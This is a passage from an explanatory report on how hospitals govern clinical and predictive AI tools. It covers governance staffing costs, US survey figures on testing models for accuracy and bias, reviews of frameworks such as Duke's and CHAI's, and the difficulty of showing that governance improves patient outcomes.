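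### The staff and money that governance takes

Without laboratories, each hospital has to do the work itself. Under the joint guidance, a hospital needs a way to report incidents and executives who know enough about AI to lead a committee drawn from several departments. Palmieri and colleagues think continuous monitoring may be among the most expensive parts. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* lists the expertise that existing frameworks tend to assume, including data science, statistics, implementation science, health-record integration and quality improvement. Large academic systems employ people with these skills, but nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of those are rural.

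Paperwork alone can be a heavy burden. If a hospital spent ten minutes on each of the 373 criteria in CHAI's checklists, one tool would take about 62 hours. Five tools would take about 311 hours, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting the tests that produce the evidence. A health system with 50 tools can justify hiring someone for this, but a hospital with five would have to ask a nurse manager or an IT director to do it alongside their other duties.

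The maturity-model review proposes a scaled-down approach in which each organisation picks a target that fits its resources. The model has five levels, from "Initial/Ad Hoc" to "Leading", with benchmarks in seven areas of governance. Letting organisations choose their target is more realistic than asking a rural clinic to copy Duke. But a sepsis alert can do as much harm to a patient in a clinic at the lowest level as in a hospital at the highest, so a hospital that can manage only basic governance should use only tools that need no more than that.

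Organisations can also share staff. Chandra Beasley, who directs IT for an association of community health centres in South Carolina, praised CHAI's playbooks for taking account of the centres' shared services and limited capacity. A shared team could write policies, negotiate contracts, keep the inventory and run the statistics on each member's data. Vanderbilt Health already monitors more than 300 live models on one dashboard, which suggests that a central team can monitor many tools once it has the data connections.

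Some jobs have to be done on site, such as switching a tool off at short notice and noticing that staff have stopped opening alerts. A shared team could train someone at the clinic to do them, but a clinic that can't spare anyone shouldn't run a high-risk alert.

### What hospitals say they do

National surveys give a rough idea of how far hospitals follow this kind of advice. The best recent figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal data brief based on the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital IT. The association invited every US hospital to take part between April and September 2024, and 51% of the non-federal acute care hospitals replied. The analysts weighted the answers to make the sample resemble hospitals nationally.

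They found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to the health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Use varied widely between types of hospital:

| Comparison | Less likely to use it | More likely to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a health system | Independent: 37% | Part of a system: 86% |
| Number of beds | Fewer than 100: 59% | 400 or more: 96% |
| Critical access status (very small, remote hospitals) | Critical access: 50% | Other: 80% |
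| Location | Rural: 56% | Urban: 81% |
| Health-record vendor | All other vendors: 50% | Market leader: 90% |

The gap between independent hospitals and members of a system is 49 percentage points, larger than the gaps by size or location. This fits the idea that a small hospital can manage AI if it shares a parent organisation's staff and software. However, hospitals in systems may also differ from independent ones in other ways.

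Chang and colleagues also report how many of the hospitals with predictive AI tested it:

| Type of check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

An earlier and better-known study gives lower numbers. In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, and of those, 61% tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. These figures closely match the federal ones for hospitals that tested most or all of their models in 2023, but both sources use the same survey, so they don't confirm each other independently. A reader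 could conclude that most hospitals neglect bias or that three-quarters check for it, depending on whether the figure counts only hospitals that tested most or all of their models or also those that tested some. The lower figure is more useful for judging safety, since a hospital that tests one model in ten still counts as testing "some".

Nong's team also found that local testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a system or had built their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The researchers suggested that other hospitals might skip testing because of its cost, because they lack technical skill or a financial incentive, or because they believe that the harms are small or that nobody requires it. Better guidance could correct those beliefs, but it wouldn't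 give hospitals the money to hire a statistician.

Hospitals that buy a vendor's model are less likely to test it than those that build their own, even though the buyers know less about how it works. Critical access hospitals, other rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, so their patients may miss out on useful tools but are also less exposed to untested ones. Patients are most exposed to a bad model in hospitals that can afford to buy AI but not to check it.

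In the 2024 federal survey, 15% of hospitals with predictive AI did not know whether they tested it for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether they tested it for bias. The respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, the hospital probably has no central record of its tests. Yet 66% of hospitals said a committee or task force for predictive AI was responsible for evaluation, and 74% named more than one responsible group. Sharing responsibility this widely may leave nobody clearly in charge, as HAIP's interviewees had found with monitoring.

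All these figures rely on what hospitals reported about themselves, and the survey doesn't establish how good their tests were. A hospital could report testing for bias whether it compared results for two large groups or examined ten groups in detail. Weighting can correct for differences in size and location between hospitals that replied and those that didn't, but not for the possibility that hospitals with poor governance were less willing to reply.

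The survey also covers only part of what hospitals now run. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a single year. Duke's registration rule covers algorithms that may affect patient care, so a hospital that copied it might leave out billing software, which can raise patients' costs. In the same 2024 survey, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in the health record, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, but the testing figures don't apply to those tools. Because hospitals answered in 2024, the results can't show whether the later guidance and certification have changed anything.

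### What reviews of the frameworks measure

Two systematic reviews published in 2026 compare governance frameworks, and they give rather different impressions of Duke's. The maturity-model review checked each framework's coverage of seven areas, from organisational structure to monitoring. ABCDS Oversight was one of only two frameworks that covered all seven. The guidance from CHAI and the Joint Commission covered six, as did Stanford's FURM and HEAAL, which is HAIP's procedure for assessing health equity. The review's list of frameworks includes neither HAIP's eight decision points nor CHAI's original blueprint.

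Alami and colleagues rated the quality of 19 frameworks. They scored each from 1 to 7 on its participants, account of the problem, methods, recommendations and how far others could implement it, then converted the total to a percentage. Duke's 2022 framework scored 47% and its 2024 guide 43%, both "moderate". A 2023 framework by Kim and colleagues, apparently the HAIP paper, scored 37%, or "low". They didn't rate CHAI's guidance.

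These labels exaggerate small differences. The reviewers split the 19 frameworks into thirds, so "low" means in the bottom third of this group rather than below a fixed standard. The HAIP paper and Duke's 2024 guide are two points apart out of a possible 30. Slightly higher scores for HAIP's methods and recommendations could have moved it up a category.

Seventeen of the 19 frameworks scored 3 or less out of 7 for implementation. Duke's 2022 framework scored 2, although Duke was using it on 52 models at the time. The score reflects how much a paper reports about feasibility, resources, barriers and use elsewhere, not whether anyone has made the framework work. By that measure, Duke's paper gives other hospitals little help. Alami and colleagues also found that 14 of the frameworks stated the need to identify a problem before choosing AI, but none supplied a tool for doing so.

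Coverage scores have a similar weakness, because a framework gets credit for monitoring if it contains recommendations on monitoring, whether or not a hospital could carry them out. Suppose one framework has a sentence on each of the seven areas and another has only a complete, tested method for silent evaluation. The first would score seven and the second would score one, but the second might do more to protect patients from a bad sepsis alert. A committee can use these reviews to find missing topics, such as cost or patient consent, but it shouldn't choose a framework by its score.

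### Whether governance helps patients

None of the publications that set out the three frameworks compares patients' outcomes in hospitals that follow them with outcomes elsewhere. The evidence that the frameworks make care safer is indirect. Local tests can reveal serious faults, as Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model did, and hospitals sometimes drop a tool after a silent trial. A hospital with a good process will probably run more of these tests and act on them more often. But Chang and colleagues, who measured how often hospitals test, leave the effect of different frameworks on testing to future research.

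A simple comparison of hospitals wouldn't settle it. Those that govern AI well tend to have more money and to belong to large systems, and they might have better results for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The effect may also be too small to see easily. Suppose good governance reduced deaths among patients with sepsis from 20% to 18%, which would be a large benefit. With the same 5% and 80% settings used earlier for detecting a decline in a tool, a study would need about

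(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000

patients with sepsis in each group. A hospital with 700 cases a year would take nearly nine years to collect that many. Several hospitals could do it faster, but patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results, so the study would need more of them.

The benefits of clinical AI tools are often uncertain, so the effect of governing them is even harder to measure. Mark Sendak has said that AI "hasn't had its penicillin moment", meaning that it hasn't had a widespread effect on clinical outcomes in many settings.

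Governance can also do harm by delaying good tools. Suppose a health system is considering ten tools, seven good ones that each prevent four deaths a year and three bad ones that each cause two. If it launches all ten at once and never checks them, it prevents a net 22 deaths a year, or 44 over two years. If it first spends three months on a review that rejects the three bad tools and approves the rest, it prevents 21 deaths in the first year and 28 in the second, a total of 49. If the review takes six months, the total falls to 42, two fewer than with no review. The break-even point is about five months.

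The numbers are invented, but to judge its own process a hospital would need real figures for how long reviews take, how many tools they stop, and how good or bad those tools would have been. Duke's published accounts leave out the first two. This reasoning supports a fast route for low-risk tools and a deadline for each review, provided the committee can extend the deadline when the evidence is poor.

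Health systems could also collect better evidence as they introduce governance. A system with 20 hospitals could introduce checkpoints at ten of them, chosen at random, and at the other ten a year later. During that year, it could compare the two groups on how long tools took to reach patients, how many faults staff found before and after launch, and how often alerts led to useful treatment. These results would appear much sooner than a difference in deaths. They would also give hospitals that skip local testing because of its cost a better idea of what they are giving up.
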